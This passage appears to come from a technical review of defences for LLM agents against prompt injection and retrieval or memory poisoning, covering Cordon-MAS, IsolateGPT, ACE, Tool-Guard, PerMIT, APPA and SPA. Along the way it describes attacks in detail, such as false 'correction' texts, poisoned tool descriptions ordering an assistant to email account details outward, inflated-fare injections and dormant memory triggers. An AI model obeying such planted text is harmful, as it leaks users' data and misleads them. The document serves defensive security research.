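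Cordon-MAS is also vulnerable to CorruptRAG-AS, the attack that presents a false claim as a correction of outdated information. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a single such text succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. Cordon-MAS's developers tested a variant with five planted texts per question. On SciFact, ordinary RAG endorsed the false claim 62% of the time, compared with 60% for Cordon-MAS with its original Auditor.

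An improved Auditor, which also checks each claim's plausibility against the model's existing knowledge, cut this to 26%. On NQ, attack success fell from 10% to zero, while the Gate blocked half the questions.

The plausibility check partly defeats the purpose of retrieval. A genuine correction to an old scientific finding contradicts what the model learned in training, just as a false one does, so the Auditor might reject it too.

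The results also varied greatly between random samples of questions. In the main test, Confundo succeeded against the original Auditor on 2.0% of 50 SciFact questions. On a new sample of 100, the same Auditor certified nearly every planted claim it received, and the attack succeeded 46.9% of the time. The improved Auditor lowered this to 26.5%. The rate for ordinary RAG was 65.3%.

The developers consider the larger sample more reliable for SciFact but keep the smaller one in their main comparison. The 2.1% average is therefore a poor guide to how the system would perform on other questions. The larger samples still show a real benefit on SciFact. On NQ, attack success was 4.0% with Cordon-MAS and 8.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

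### Whether models notice a lie and repeat it anyway

The developers justify the separate roles by claiming that models can detect contradictions in retrieved text and still act on the poisoned version, which they call a monitoring-control gap. When they told a single model to look for contradictions, ignore suspicious claims and then answer, average attack success on SciFact and NQ fell only from 34% to 24%. They report that the model still endorsed false claims after noting contradictions in its reasoning.

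The 24% doesn't show how often the model had identified the particular claim it then repeated, and in some of these cases it may not have noticed anything. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a language model used as a detector caught only 10% of CorruptRAG-AS attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean cases. The developers also report that the model answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. That figure and the 24% add up to more than 100%, even though their scoring counts "I don't know" as resisting the attack. At least one of the figures must therefore cover a different set of answers or use a different definition.

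Another of their tests separated detection from action. One model call classified the retrieved documents as safe or dangerous. If it classified them as dangerous, a second call answered from the model's own knowledge. Attack success fell to 10%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were presumably ones the first call had missed. This supports the more modest claim that a warning is more effective when software acts on it than when the model that read the poisoned documents has to. The strongest evidence for the gap between detection and action comes from Dong and colleagues, whose probes detected injections in agents that the attacks had already hijacked, but that work concerned instructions, not false facts.

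### Attention and the words on the cards

The developers also argue that separation within one context is impossible because of how attention works. At each position t, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors vⱼ from the tokens the model has read so far:

hₜ = Σ αₜⱼ vⱼ

The standard formula makes every weight αₜⱼ greater than zero. A prompt can therefore reduce the weight on a suspicious passage but can't make it zero, and any remaining influence passes to later layers. The developers present this as an informal explanation, not a proof.

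This argument explains why no prompt can guarantee separation, but a small influence needn't change the answer. Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 and the attacker's word 0.03. If the planted text shifts each by 0.01, the correct word is still by far the most likely. The argument applies only to prompts, because the software that runs a model can block attention between chosen parts of the input.

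The same argument applies to Cordon-MAS, whose governing rule is that no model able to write the final answer may read untrusted evidence in natural language. But the entity, relation and object on a claim card are natural language, and the Extractor is prompted to copy factual statements verbatim where possible. If the Auditor certifies a planted card, the Synthesizer attends to the attacker's words like any other text. FIDES would class such a field as free text, the least trusted type under its policies.

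An object field could therefore carry an instruction as well as a false fact. The published tests cover only false facts, so they don't show whether an instruction would get past the Auditor. An injection could also target the Extractor, which reads the documents directly and fills in the source number on each card. If the injection made the Extractor attribute one false claim to several documents, the claim would appear to have more support even if the attacker had planted only one document. Having ordinary software record the source would prevent this.

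### Whether 60% is the best attainable

The developers call answering 60% of clean questions "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no feasible system could answer more without letting more attacks through. To support this, they varied the number of planted documents from one to five among ten retrieved. For this test, they counted an attack as successful if the answer cited a planted document. Attack success stayed at or below 2% with Cordon-MAS and ranged from 39% to 98% with ordinary RAG.

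Such a comparison can show that none of the tested systems did better on both measures, but it can't rule out an untested system that would. The development of Cordon-MAS suggests that one is possible, because three prompt changes raised the share of SciFact questions it answered from 14% to 74% without changing which model could read what. The developers expect further gains from better prompts. They also say that the Auditor could consider a document's provenance, which might let it accept a true fact that appears in only one trusted file.

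## Sandboxed applications that must be chosen by description: IsolateGPT and ACE

Cordon-MAS separates documents from the model that writes the answer, while other designs separate applications from one another. Assistants such as ChatGPT can use third-party applications, each with a description in ordinary language and an interface for exchanging data. Usually one model reads every application's description and output in a single context, so a malicious ride-hailing application can insert an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fares.

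A sandboxed design gives each application its own model instance and memory, and a central component routes requests between them. To choose an application, that component has to compare the request with descriptions written by third parties. This is semantic matching over untrusted text, used to select applications instead of documents.

### IsolateGPT: a hub and isolated instances

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, describe such a system, which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. It handles a request as follows:

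1. The planner in the central hub, a language model, reads the request, the conversation history and the applications' descriptions. It chooses a main application and any others that might help.
2. The hub searches its own memory for data the application will need and asks the user for permission to share it.
3. The application's model instance, running in a separate process, plans how to fulfil the request.
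4. If the instance needs help, it asks the hub for a function, such as fetching a file. The hub returns the required message format without naming the application that provides the function.
5. The hub relays the request and the response, each with the user's permission. Ordinary software handles these messages and drops any in the wrong format.

A format can ensure that a date field contains a date, but a free-text field can still carry an injection, so Wu and colleagues rely on the user to screen such messages. The permission dialog includes a warning if the exchange was not in the hub's plan. Users can give permission once, for a session or permanently, but they must approve every irreversible action, such as sending an email. The design tries to stop an attack in a malicious email from spreading to other applications, but not to protect the email application itself.

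In the security test, 20.2% of 1,598 attacks succeeded against an unprotected version of the system. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% of the attacks led to a permission dialog, always with a warning. The user could still refuse, so this figure is not an attack success rate. In their talk slides, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a range of 0% to 15.2% for attacks that steal data from another application, compared with 34.4% without protection. The upper figure matches the share of those attacks that produced a dialog. The tests did not measure how often real users would approve.

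The next table gives results on ordinary tasks. In the timing tests, the software granted every permission automatically, so the times do not include the time a user would spend reading the permission dialogs.

| Type of query | Number | Correct answers, both systems | Average time, unprotected | Average time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 42 | – | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One application | 20 | 100% | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
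| Several applications | 20 | 100% | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several applications exchanging data | 21 | 95% | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of the queries, but 62 of the 103 queries used at most one application. For queries that used several applications, the average time roughly doubled. On a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much.

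### What applications lose when they cannot share context

The equal scores are weak evidence about the value of shared context. In the test with several applications, for example, the system typed words using a separate application for each letter, which requires no background knowledge.

One of Wu and colleagues' case studies shows the problem better. A user booked a doctor's appointment, giving a name, an email address and details of recent heart surgery, and later asked for a flight to Paris. The unprotected system passed the medical details to the travel application. IsolateGPT's hub proposed sharing the same data, and the user refused. The refusal also withheld the name and email address, so the user had to enter them again. Wu and colleagues consider this extra effort a necessary trade-off. Sharing only the name and email address would have avoided it, but the hub would have to determine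 that an airline needs a name but not a diagnosis.

An isolated instance can also fail to request something it needs. Suppose a supplier's email offers "the same terms as last time", and those terms are in a file on the company's cloud drive. The email application's model has to infer that a file might help and then describe it in a request. The drive application's model has to find the file without the email in its context.

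### Attacks through descriptions and results

IsolateGPT's planner depends on honest application descriptions. Wu and colleagues assume that an app store has vetted these descriptions, and their slides show the planner receiving "sanitized tool info". But their threat model also includes malicious applications that users install from outside the store.

Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, a paper presented at NDSS in 2026, drop the assumption that descriptions are honest. They demonstrated three attacks on the public version of IsolateGPT. In each, the user wants fares from two applications, MetroHail and QuickRide, and QuickRide is malicious:

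- QuickRide's description tells the planner to use it instead of MetroHail. The planner leaves MetroHail out, and the user sees only QuickRide's fare.
- QuickRide's result tells the hub to report a fare of $54 for QuickRide and an inflated $85 for MetroHail. The hub repeats both figures to the user.
- QuickRide's result claims that criminals are using all fare calculators to distribute drugs. The hub stops before calling MetroHail and reports a technical error.

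The inflated-fare attack closely resembles one that IsolateGPT stopped in its own case study, where the malicious instruction had no effect outside QuickRide's instance. This time, the instruction left the instance as part of the result, and a model in the hub read it while preparing the answer. The three demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but Li and colleagues do not report how often they succeed.

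### ACE: a plan made before seeing any application

Li and colleagues' alternative is called ACE, for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. Like the dual-model pattern, it keeps untrusted text from the planner, but it also hides the tool descriptions, which FIDES treats as trusted. It works in three phases:

1. A model reads only the user's request and, optionally, a trusted note about the setting. It invents the applications it would like to use, giving each a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs, then writes a short program that calls them. To summarise a file, it might invent DocumentLoader and TextSummarizer.
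2. The system matches each invented application to an installed one and checks the resulting program against flow rules.
3. The system runs the program, with each application in its own container. It treats results as data and never lets a model use them to choose the next step.

To find matches, software first uses embeddings to discard installed applications whose descriptions are too far from the invented one. A model then compares each remaining application with the invented one separately and writes code to convert between their inputs and outputs. Because the model doesn't compare QuickRide with MetroHail, QuickRide's description can't cause it to leave MetroHail out. When QuickRide returned an instruction instead of a number, ACE showed a type error for QuickRide and the correct fare for MetroHail.

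The flow rules use a lattice of labels like Denning's. Each installed application has a clearance. If an application with clearance f receives data labelled x₁ to xₙ, ACE requires

x₁ ⊔ … ⊔ xₙ ⊑ f

The result then takes the label f. If the program would send bank details labelled "financial" to an email application cleared only for "personal" data, ACE rejects that match and looks for another. If no permitted combination exists, ACE stops. The check also follows data through conditions and loops. In one example, a loop sends a variable over the network and then stores bank details in it, so the second pass leaks the details. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee privacy, because the plans use a restricted form of Python, whose behaviour is hard to analyse.

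The choice of application affects privacy even when the plan is right. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of an assistant that can process records on its own computer or send them to a hosted service. Both options may complete the task, but the hosted service discloses the records to another party.

### What a description can still influence in ACE

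ACE uses applications' descriptions during matching. An attacker who guesses which application the planner will invent can write a similar description, much as the PoisonedRAG attackers matched their text to a question. In 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench (ASB), ACE called an attacker's application three times, each time because the description suited the task. In one case, it matched an invented MarketDataAnalysis to the attacker's MarketAnalysisTool. Li and colleagues reasonably don't count these calls as successful injections, but a malicious application chosen this way would receive any data its clearance allowed and could return a false answer of the right type.

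The model that judges each pair also reads the installed application's description. An injection in that description might cause the model to approve a bad match or write faulty conversion code. The two injection benchmarks put their attacks in applications' results, so they did not test this.

On one of them, InjecAgent, ACE never called an attacker's application in the 1,054 cases. It called the expected application in 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a third of the attempts to match the expected application failed. Unlike these figures, the results on the LangChain tasks, which Wu and colleagues had also used, show whether the final answers were correct.

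| Task | IsolateGPT, GPT-4 | ACE, GPT-4o | ACE, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with one application | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Typing with 26 applications | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Questions about a database | 95% | 81% | 86% |

ACE's lower scores suggest that planning without seeing the tools hurts performance, although the comparison is rough because the models differ. Li and colleagues also gave the planner some help by writing its trusted note from the description of each task. Matching can be expensive, since the number of pairs grows with the number of both invented and installed applications. With GPT-4o, a query cost about 1 cent with one application installed and 55 cents with 26.

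ACE's programs can branch on results. To check whether Bob and Alice live in the same city, one program looked up both people's locations and compared them. But a program can't add a step that the planner didn't include, even if a document the user trusts contains instructions for one. ACE also treats each request separately, so it doesn't yet support follow-up questions.

### Poisoned descriptions of tools that nobody calls

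A tool's description can cause harm even if the planner never selects the tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, gives the example of a bank assistant with a tool for backing up accounts. An attacker adds an instruction to the tool's description that the assistant must email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. When the user asks for a transfer, the planner adds the email to its plan and never calls the backup tool.

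This works because an ordinary planner π chooses its next action aₜ from its current state mₜ and the descriptions of all n tools:

aₜ ~ π(mₜ, {d₁, …, dₙ})

A poisoned description therefore stays in the planner's context at every step, whereas an attack through an injected email can begin only after the agent reads the email.

Shi and colleagues poisoned about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, choosing ones that agents rarely use. They tested five existing defences and their own, Tool-Guard, with GPT-4o. DRIFT and Progent restrict tool calls by policy, and the attacks on them included extra text to mislead those policies. The figures without a defence vary because each row comes from a separate test.

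| Defence | Attack success, without | With | Ordinary tasks completed, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3% | 19.6% | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| Removing irrelevant tools | 42.3% | 10.3% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 39.2% | 43.3% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| DRIFT | 20.6% | 24.7% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
| Progent | 32.0% | 19.6% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3% | 2.1% | 76.3% | 72.2% |

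Before each tool call, Tool-Guard has a model check whether the call fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the request or earlier results. If a call fails this check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list and plans again. It considers the two lists separately, so a poisoned description on one should not affect the choice of tools on the other. The suspicious tool remains available because it may be harmless. For example, instructions in another tool's description may have led the planner to misuse an ordinary email tool.

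Most of the protection came from the check. When Shi and colleagues kept the check but removed the separate lists, attack success stayed at 2.1%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.2% to 55.7%. The lists mainly helped the agent continue after a rejected call.

It is also unclear how strictly Tool-Guard separates the lists. The algorithm queries the planner once for each list, but the published prompt gives the planner both lists together, with an instruction not to mix them. If the experiments used that prompt, the separation depended on the planner obeying the instruction, as it does in the marking methods described earlier. The paper also says that the check never reads poisoned descriptions, but the check's published prompt includes the description of the tool under review.

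Attacks adapted to Tool-Guard succeeded at most 2.1% of the time, but Shi and colleagues ran them on GPT-4o-mini, where the original attack succeeded only 10.3% of the time without a defence. Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as many tokens and took 3.7 times as long as an unprotected agent. It also failed on some legitimate requests that resembled attacks, such as a request to summarise an article from a Slack channel and send it to Alice, which was similar to the attacker's goal of posting messages to a leak channel.

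ACE should prevent a poisoned app description from adding a step, because its planner writes the program before it receives any app descriptions. Shi and colleagues did not include ACE in their comparison.

### More agents, less label spread, more connections

Splitting work among isolated instances should also limit label creep, because a sensitive result affects only the instances it reaches. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with networks of agents. Each task was a random set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which needed the results of others. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received labelled data, even just to pass it on, kept the label for the rest of the task.

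The study measures utility loss as

L = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

A call counts as sensitive if it introduces the label or the agent making it already has the label. If 12 of 20 calls are sensitive, L is 0.6. The researchers use the number of connections between agents as a rough measure of the burden of monitoring.

As they increased the number of agents from 5 to 20, utility loss fell. More direct connections also reduced it, because data passed through fewer intermediate agents. Across nine layouts, the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible connections present) reached −0.96. But if every agent can contact every other, n agents have

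n(n − 1) / 2

connections to monitor. That is 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Sparser layouts need fewer, and some random ones came close to the full network's utility.

A star layout, in which all messages pass through a central agent, has few connections but spreads labels further. With five agents and four tool calls that introduced the label, it lost about 5 percentage points more utility than a network with exactly the connections each task needed. IsolateGPT has a similar layout. Its relay is ordinary software that could label each message separately, but its hub also keeps a memory of everything that passes through.

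Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all banking, reduced the loss in every layout but never eliminated it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will still need declassification.

The simulation runs without a language model, so it doesn't test whether an agent would choose the right colleague from a description, include the necessary details in a message, or complete the task with only part of the context. L counts sensitive calls, which a policy might still allow, so it doesn't measure failed tasks. The simulated agents communicate only when the task requires it. Real agents might use their extra connections to pass on more than necessary, and a fully connected network could then spread labels further than the simulation predicts. Gregory and colleagues leave tests on real workloads to future work.

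## Memory and long-running agents: PerMIT and APPA

ACE starts every request without memory of earlier ones, but people expect an assistant to remember what they told it last month. An agent that saves what it reads can also save an attack, which can then affect more than the current request. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that an agent with memory retrieves a saved false statement in every later session that matches it. In Trojan Hippo, a benchmark by Debeshee Das and colleagues, an email plants an instruction that stays dormant until the user raises a subject such as tax or health. On undefended agents, the attack worked as well after 100 harmless sessions as it did at the start.

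Screening memories before saving them helps only with simple attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such defences become much less effective when an attack combines several entries or waits for a trigger. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly.

*Utility Under Attack* tried a different approach, in which the search ranks each memory by its similarity to the question plus a bonus for a trustworthy source. The results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence (p = 0.80). An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the score be

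s + w·t

where s is similarity, t is 1 for a trusted source and 0 otherwise, and w is the size of the bonus. If a planted memory has a similarity of 0.95 and the true, trusted one has 0.85, w must be above 0.10 for the true one to win. But if a useful web page has a similarity of 0.90 and an irrelevant trusted note has 0.82, w must be below 0.08 for the page to win. No value of w gets both right. The paper suggests reserving places in the search results by source instead, but did not build such a system.

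The agent still has to find the right memory by its meaning. According to *SPA*, showing stored text to the planner lets an old attack back in, but hiding all of it makes the memory useless.

### PerMIT: searching a store the agent cannot read

PerMIT, the memory system of Jiang and colleagues, keeps memory in blocks labelled by origin.

| Label | Content | Can the protected agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
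| T | Text the user typed | Yes |
| U | Tool results, pasted text and the reader's summaries | No |
| C | A value this user approved | Yes |
| PC | Notes the agent wrote | Yes, but they can't authorise a sensitive action |
| CC | A shared value that enough users approved | Yes |

The protected agent makes the plans and calls the tools. When it needs untrusted content, it receives an opaque handle such as h₃, like a variable in FIDES. The software returns the same handle whether a search succeeds, finds nothing or fails, so an attacker can't signal to the agent by controlling the outcome of searches.

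A quarantined reader, which has no tools, does the searching:

1. The software loads the U blocks into a programming environment as a variable. The reader can't see any other blocks.
2. The reader model receives the query and a short description of the variable. It writes code to print parts of the store and hands long blocks to further model calls, so the store can be larger than any context window.
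3. The reader copies the value it finds word for word and cites the block it came from. It can also write a summary in a fixed format.
4. The software checks the format and confirms that the cited blocks exist. If either check fails, the handle refers to nothing.

An attacker's text can still influence which passage the handle refers to.

### The dentist's telephone number

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the system with two sessions. In the first:

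1. The user types "Dentist: Dr. Lee, 555-0100", which becomes a T block.
2. The agent searches the web for the dentist. One result contains an instruction to forward the user's saved files to an outside address. The software stores the pages as U blocks and tells the agent only that the search ran.
3. The agent requests a summary of the dentist notes and receives a handle. The summary may include the planted instruction, but it is also a U block.

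In the second session, the user asks the agent to email Dr. Lee's number to their sister and types her address:

4. The agent asks the reader for the dentist's contact details and receives h₃.
5. The agent calls the email tool with the sister's address and h₃ as the message. The address passes because it exactly matches what the user typed. The handle triggers a confirmation gate, which displays the exact text, its source and the user's task.
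6. If the text is the planted instruction, the approver rejects it and the agent sends nothing. If it is "555-0100", the approver accepts it, and the software sends exactly that text.

Acceptance also makes the number trusted. The software creates a C block with the approved text and leaves the original block untrusted. The agent can then read the number and email it again without asking, but must ask before using it with another sensitive tool.

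The user had already typed this number in the first session, so the agent could have used the trusted copy. The agent requested approval because every handle triggers the gate, even when the hidden text matches a trusted value. A planted page could also have supplied a wrong number. The gate would have displayed that number exactly as supplied, and the approver would have had to notice the mistake.

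Approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose. Suppose the user approves a message that consists only of an email address. The agent could later use the same address as a recipient without asking again, because the rule ignores which email field the value goes into.

### What the theorems prove

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and check the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a proof-checking program. One property, Action Integrity, is that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is text the user typed or text the user approved for that tool. The proof assumes that the software labels blocks correctly, never alters them and displays them faithfully, and that each approval reflects what the user intends. A model acting as approver can violate this last assumption.

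Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, typed input, random choices and timing of events. The untrusted content may differ in any way. If DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the approver decided, then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

where B is everything the protected agent does. An attacker can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing something in that record. The theorem doesn't make the displayed text harmless or the decisions correct, and it excludes leaks through timing.

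The Lean check covers a single user's memory, while the proofs for shared memory and some batch operations are on paper. Neither kind of proof shows that a product implements the model correctly. One of the comparison defences, an information-flow policy meant to stop every attack, let 2 of 20 attacks through in two of its tests with the model GLM-5. Its email search marked the session untrusted in one part of the program, but the part that guarded outgoing mail never received the mark.

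### Utility, attacks and the work of approving

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo. Each cell below gives utility, then attack success, in per cent. Utility is the harmonic mean of seven capability scores, so a score of zero on any one capability makes it zero. The first three rows use an ordinary RAG memory.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
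| No defence | 82 / 0 | 67 / 10 | 54 / 80 | 99 / 20 |
| Model audits each memory | 53 / 0 | 64 / 5 | 55 / 0 | 91 / 0 |
| Information-flow policy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| PerMIT, approves everything | 96 / 0 | 91 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, always decides correctly | 96 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 86 / 0 |
| PerMIT, agent's own model decides | 90 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 79 / 0 |
| PerMIT, small Qwen model decides | 77 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 80 / 0 |

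PerMIT kept far more utility than the information-flow policy. It also beat undefended RAG on three of the four models, but its reader uses a different search method from RAG. No test ran the same reader without the gate, so the gain over RAG can't be credited to the security design.

The approve-everything row shows that few attacks depended on the approver. The reader had often already dropped or refused the harmful text, so the zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence of how well a model recognises an attack. Jiang and colleagues also did not search for attacks tailored to the models at the gate.

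The approvers also rejected some harmless requests. The agent's own model wrongly rejected 3% to 14% of them across seven models, and the small approvers rejected 5% to 34%. On the three models with detailed counts, the gate was used about once per ordinary test task. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how long a person would take to review these requests, but one request per task is enough to raise Willison's concern about careless approvals.

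### Reusing other people's approvals

PerMIT can reduce the number of requests by sharing approvals. In the tested setting, a shared item becomes "community-confirmed" for a tool after 10 approvals. If someone rejects it first, a panel of up to 31 later users decides, and 20 acceptances clear the item.

Suppose an attacker controls two approving accounts, one of which can join the panel, and each honest reviewer detects a poisoned item with probability 0.6. The ordinary route requires eight honest reviewers to miss the item, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel route requires at least 19 of 30 honest members to accept it, which has a probability of about 0.83%. These probabilities add up to the paper's bound of 0.896% per attempt. Requiring more approvals lowers only the first probability, so the bound depends more on how carefully reviewers check items than on how many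 must approve them.

This calculation is less reassuring when reviewers make the same mistakes, which raised the risk in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. Yet in their test with up to 90 agents, one model family wrote, checked and reviewed all the shared knowledge. None of the 12 planted injections became community-confirmed. On telephone-support tasks, filtered shared knowledge raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score from 0.65 to 0.80, while unfiltered knowledge raised it to 0.88. Unfiltered knowledge also led to higher scores for the other two models, so the filter may have discarded useful lessons.

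### APPA: what to do after a refusal

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) start with a blocked action and ask what could make it permissible. The corresponding author has an email address at Archestra, a company in the agent software market, so the comparison with a competing design calls for some caution.

APPA uses the reader sets and trust levels described earlier, and checks a tool call against the label the context would have after the call. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step. The context is still public before the call, so a check of the current label would allow the call. APPA also checks the actual result before the agent reads it, in case the tool returned something unexpected.

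Reading more data can never repair a failed trust or recipient check, since it never loosens a label. APPA therefore offers the agent other routes:

- A prerequisite step, such as logging a legal clearance before sending contract terms, satisfies a rule about the order of actions.
- An authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a model, approves one exact call. The approval expires with that call.
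- A trusted transformation, such as a program that removes personal details, produces a version with a less restrictive label.
- An isolated branch reads the data in a temporary copy of the agent's context, which leaves the original context's label unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent needs to read a customer ticket that only internal staff may see, file a public issue on GitHub, and send an email. When the agent tries to open the ticket, APPA warns that doing so would restrict the context to internal readers and prevent the agent from filing the public issue.

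The agent can open the ticket in a branch. Before the branch reads anything, the agent sets a return format, perhaps a severity level and a component name. The branch reads the ticket and returns those two values, and the software discards the rest of the branch's context. If the company's policy allows these values to be public, the agent can file the issue. Alternatively, a trusted program can clean the ticket before the agent reads it.

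The agent can also accept the restriction and read the ticket directly, but it can then never file the public issue in that context. An authority must approve the exact email before APPA sends it to an outside recipient. The context remains restricted to internal readers after APPA sends the email.

The return format excludes free text, so the branch can't pass on a paragraph explaining why the customer is angry. As with FIDES's typed answers, an injection can still make the branch return a false severity level. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

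### APPA's proofs and tests

Kravchenko and colleagues give pen-and-paper proofs that a hijacked agent cannot forge an approval, extend it to another call or widen what an authority may approve, and that APPA finds a route past a refusal whenever its registered rules contain one. Both results assume that the tools' labels and the trusted programs are correct. If a tool has no label, APPA treats the label as unknown and blocks any action whose checks depend on it, unless a registered program can supply it.

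The tests used three models and two kinds of prompt, one of which encouraged the agent to follow instructions in documents. AgentThreatBench is an existing benchmark, while Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks, to test APPA's mechanisms. The table gives the ranges across models and prompts.

| System | AgentThreatBench, tasks completed | Attack success | Bench-Corp, tasks completed | Attack success |
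|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83–98% | 12–67% | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| FIDES, label checks only | 56–74% | 0–31% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES, with hiding and quarantine | 24–74% | 0–25% | 36–46% | 27–35% |
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exactly who may receive a file. FIDES might have done better in the comparison with policies that included those rules. The 1,320 runs without a successful attack also repeat only 44 task designs.

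The evidence for the recovery routes is stronger. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the offered remedies. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so the higher completion rate did not come from weaker enforcement.

APPA did worst on the memory-poisoning tasks, completing 146 of 300. About 30% of the runs failed on three tasks that required an exact phrase, which the restricted answers often lacked even when correct. FIDES with label checks alone completed all 150 memory tasks under the standard prompt, but let through 103 attacks in 150 runs under the other prompt.

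Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because GPT-5.6 Luna, with no defence, followed none of the benchmark's injections in 160 office-task runs. Even a defence that did nothing would appear perfect when tested on that model. The result applies to AgentDojo's fixed attacks, not to adaptive ones.

### SPA: choosing a memory by its description

*SPA* has the planner write a complete program before any tool runs, as ACE does, but also lets the program use results saved from earlier requests. The software stores each result with its label. Later planners see only the result's format, the request that produced it and a description of what it should contain. An earlier planner wrote that description before the tool ran, so no attacker's text could affect it.

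In the paper's example, a user asks on Monday for an invoice from Acme, and the agent saves it. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner recognises the saved result from its description and writes a plan to pay it, without reading the instruction. Before running the plan, the software finds that the untrusted account number would reach the payment tool and rejects the plan if that tool requires trusted input.

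This search method can miss information the planner did not expect. If Monday's document turned out to be a notice that Acme had cancelled the invoice, it would still be described as an invoice, and a planner searching for cancellations might never retrieve it.

The tests used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests.

| Test | Tasks completed, no label checks | With checks | Attack success, no label checks | With checks |
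|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks nearly halved utility and produced almost no measured gain in security. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly all these attacks, most of which were attempts to redirect the agent. The checks are meant for cases like the false account number, and the paper acknowledges that its attacks hardly tested delayed memory poisoning. Even showing stored values to the planner raised attack success only to 0.6%.

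Finding saved results was less of a problem. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the needed result 89.9% of the time when an earlier request had stored it. Including cases where nothing had been stored lowers the rate to 73.4%.

### Who can release untrusted content

In PerMIT, the person or model at the gate decides after reading text the attacker may have written. A person will probably recognise an order to forward files, but has little basis for judging a plausible telephone number. A model at the gate is also exposed to instructions in the text it is judging, even if that text never reaches the protected agent.

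In APPA, an administrator decides in advance which transformations and return formats to trust, so an attacker can choose a false value but can't change the format. When an authority approves a call, the call may contain the attacker's words, but the authority's registered powers limit the damage. For example, an authority that may approve only emails to existing customers can't be tricked into approving a call that sends a file to a stranger. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that authorities based on models may make mistakes, and leave approval fatigue to future work.

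In SPA, an administrator sets the rules before the agent reads anything, and no person or model makes exceptions while the agent runs. This prevents an attacker from talking the system into an exception, but the user can't get one either. If the dentist's number had come only from the web and the email tool required trusted input, SPA would block the agent from emailing it to the user's sister, even if the user knew the number was right.
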